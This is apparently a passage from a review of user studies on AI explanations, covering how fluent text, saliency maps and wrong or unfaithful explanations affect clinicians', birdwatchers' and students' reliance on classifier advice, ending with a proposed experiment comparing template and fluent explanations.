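The scores don't show how explanations affect the people who use them. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students examine 80 chest X-rays each. They mainly sought people who had learned to read X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present. The suggestion was right in 70% of cases.

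Each participant saw 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a saliency map from Grad-CAM, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. A model trained on radiologists' reports wrote the explanations from the image features and the predicted finding, much like Hendricks and colleagues' bird system. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct, from 1 to 7. They did not judge faithfulness, so a text about a real lung opacity could get a 7 even if the classifier had ignored the opacity.

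Over all the cases, participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. The differences appeared when the researchers separated right suggestions from wrong ones (in percentage points of accuracy):

| Cases | Text alone compared with a map alone | Text alone compared with both |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions | −6.2 | −7.3 |
| Right suggestions with a low-rated explanation | +6.6 | +5.7 |

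Both rows reflect the fact that text made people more inclined to agree. They accepted 67.3% of suggestions accompanied by text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. This helped when the suggestion was right and its explanation poor, but did harm when the suggestion was wrong. The harm was greatest when a wrong suggestion had a comparatively high-rated explanation. Participants were then 10.1 points more likely to agree if they read the text than if they had no explanation.

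Text and map together worked best when a good explanation accompanied a right suggestion or a poor explanation accompanied a wrong one. Accuracy was then 6.3 points higher than without an explanation, 4.5 points higher than with a map alone and 7.1 points higher than with text alone. When the quality of the explanation did not match that of the suggestion, accuracy with text and map together fell by 3.9 points, just short of statistical significance. A hospital can't show only the matching explanations, because it doesn't know which suggestions are right. The benefit of combining text and map therefore depends on how often good explanations accompany right suggestions. Kayser and colleagues selected their cases to cover the whole range of ratings evenly, so this proportion may be different in a real clinic. Most of the differences are significant only at the 5% level, before any correction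 for the number of comparisons.

These results suggest how faithful explanations could protect readers, though the study did not test this. A faithful explanation of a wrong diagnosis would often cite something odd, such as a metal marker in the corner, which could alert the clinician to the error. A model trained to sound like a radiologist will tend to give a medically plausible reason instead. In one case, the system wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, the radiologists rated its explanation highly, and it misled participants.

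The clinicians' preferences would not have revealed the problem. The clinicians ranked text first, with an average rank of 1.85 out of 4, and the map last, at 3.11, slightly behind no explanation. They also thought the model with maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the researchers had kept accuracy the same in every condition.

### Birdwatchers and wrong descriptions

Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested what happens when the advice is right but the explanation is wrong. They recruited 136 participants, 83 of whom qualified as experts on a short identification test. Each participant identified 12 birds, first alone and then with an AI system's suggestion and explanation. One group read sentences from the model by Hendricks and colleagues, and the other saw the three training photographs most similar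 to the bird. Half of the suggestions were wrong, as were half of the explanations given with right suggestions and half of those given with wrong ones. A sentence counted as wrong if it didn't fit the suggested species, for example if it described a cerulean warbler's head as grey.

Non-experts who read sentences were right about 6% of the time alone and 45.8% of the time with the system. Always following the system would have scored 50%, so they probably accepted nearly all of its advice. Experts improved from 48% to 56.9%, which means they sometimes rejected wrong advice.

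The researchers also calculated how often people who had first answered wrongly switched to the system's right answer. Among non-experts, this share was 0.03 lower when the sentence was wrong, which was not a significant difference, and 0.26 lower when the example photographs were wrong. Overall accuracy with text dropped somewhat more, from 48.8% with right sentences to 42.9% with wrong ones, but this was a difference of only ten decisions out of 168. Non-experts could often have checked a phrase such as "grey head" against the photograph. Either few did so, or they noticed the mismatch and followed the advice anyway.

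Wrong example photographs were easier to notice and could serve as a warning. When the system contradicted an expert's correct answer, experts kept that answer 57% of the time if the examples showed the wrong species, but only 29% if the examples matched the suggestion. With text, the difference was small and not significant. Morrison and colleagues decline to rank the two formats, and the comparison would be unfair because three pictures of other birds are a more obvious mistake than one wrong colour. The study also had no group that received advice without an explanation, so it is unclear whether the sentences increased acceptance or whether non-experts would have followed the suggestion just as readily without them.

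### What people learn from a wrong text

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, looked at what remains after the AI system is gone. Their 160 participants classified buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. During the main task, one group worked alone, one received GPT-4o's answer, one received the answer with a fitting explanation, and one received it with an explanation that did not fit, such as typical Art Deco features for an Art Nouveau building. Afterwards, everyone classified six more buildings without help. The preprint, *Don't be Fooled* (2024), gives these results:

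| Support during the main task | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 51.3% |
| Answer only | 65.4% |
| Answer and right explanation | 72.5% |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 63.3% |

Correct explanations seem to teach people something that answers alone do not. Participants learned about as much from answers with wrong explanations as from answers alone. The preprint calls the gap between correct and wrong explanations significant, but the corrected p-value is 0.085, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The published article also reports that teams of people and AI performed worse during the main task when the explanations were wrong. The analysis covers correct answers from GPT-4o, so it does not address whether explanations help people reject wrong answers.

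This task is closer to the façade classifier than the X-rays or the birds are, and it shows another problem with plausible text. A student who uses the sky-based classifier and reads about pointed arches would learn correct architectural history but nothing about when the classifier fails.

### Whether more faithful explanations help

In the three image studies, a "wrong" explanation is one that is false about the picture or the class. Baer and colleagues instead varied how closely an explanation matched the basis of the classifier's decision. They used curves rather than images so that participants couldn't rely on recognising what they saw. Their simulated classifier based its decision on one stretch of each curve, and the explanation highlighted a region that overlapped that stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Two hundred people practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the classifier's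 decisions for 20 more.

Predictions were less accurate at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants predicted much better than chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier had used. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to how well they predicted only in the group with perfect highlighting. If this holds for text, ratings are least informative when an explanation is partly wrong.

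Highlighted curves differ greatly from sentences about photographs, so the exact thresholds don't carry over. But the experiment gives reason to doubt that readers notice every gain on a faithfulness score. For example, WeNLEX's improvement from 7.6 to 9.4 out of 100 might make no difference to a doctor. Baer and colleagues also describe an ImageNet study by Kares and colleagues in which the best of three saliency methods depended on whether the measure was people's own ratings, tests of their understanding or computed scores.

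### Fluent text or readable numbers

Several papers support the worry that good prose hides mistakes. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a polemical paper from 2026, describes a neuroradiology study in which readers took GPT-4's detailed, fluent reasons as a sign of competence and deferred to it even when its recommendations were wrong. The paper also cites an experiment in which people handled a model's wrong predictions best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier research showing that readers of long explanations tend to believe plausible text without checking its accuracy or logic.

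But a less fluent explanation only helps if people can use it. *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) collected reactions from users of a bird-identification app. One type of explanation listed a bird's parts with coefficients, much like the template of Greybox XAI. Participants said it resembled human reasoning and helped them check the system's answers, but they found the numbers overwhelming and didn't know what the coefficients meant. Saliency maps are not an easy alternative either, as the clinicians' ranking shows. Outside image classification, *Show me the evidence* (2026) cites research in which people judged the credibility of news and social media posts more accurately with text explanations than with graphical ones. It also cites cases where generated text made people rely on AI too much.

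The two positions are compatible. Non-experts can read a sentence more easily than a table of weights, and for the same reason they may be less likely to check it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what they would have done without the explanation. *Adjust for Trust* proposes showing supporting text only when a user's trust is low, because someone about to reject correct advice has more to gain from a persuasive reason than someone who already accepts everything.

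Prose can also state how sure the classifier is. In an experiment described in *Engaging with AI* (2025), written explanations hardly changed how well people's reliance on the system matched its correctness, but displaying its confidence improved the match significantly. Miller found that people don't regard a probability as a satisfying reason, but they may still need it to decide whether to follow the advice. For the façade with three parts, the warning "Renaissance came close" would be more useful than another reason for "Baroque".

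### Comparing a template with fluent prose

None of these user studies isolates the effect of fluency. Kayser and colleagues compared text with a map, but the two contained different information. Wojciechowski and colleagues gave the same records to GPT-4 and Llama 3, but both wrote fluent prose. The closest comparison is part of the bird study, in which Morrison and colleagues kept the content of each explanation the same and changed only its tone, using "definitely", "might be" or neither. Tone had no significant effect on reliance, but removing "definitely" changes an explanation much less than turning weights and part names into a paragraph.

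A fair test could use Greybox XAI, because the reasons for its predictions are known from its regression. For each prediction, researchers would produce a template sentence and a fluent version of about the same length. A second person would check that both contain the same facts, including any mention of the rival style. One group would read the template sentences and another the fluent versions. A third would see only the predictions, to show how readily people accept them without an explanation.

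Some predictions would have to be wrong and, separately, some explanations would have to give false reasons. For example, an explanation could replace the rounded arch with a pediment that is visible in the photograph but hardly affects the scores. Only such replacements test faithfulness, because the false reason still fits the picture. Participants would classify each building on their own before seeing the prediction, and the researchers would count separately how many right and wrong predictions they accepted. Afterwards, participants would predict the model's answer for new façades. Readers of a faithful explanation should do better than readers of a false one, and the researchers could also test whether that advantage is larger with the template or with prose.

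The test would have to be large. Suppose people rejected 70% of wrong predictions with a template and 64% with fluent text, a gap about the size of those in the X-ray study. Detecting that gap with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level would take about 960 decisions on wrong predictions for each format. If each person judged 20 façades, six of them misclassified, each format would need about 160 people, and somewhat more because decisions by the same person tend to be alike.
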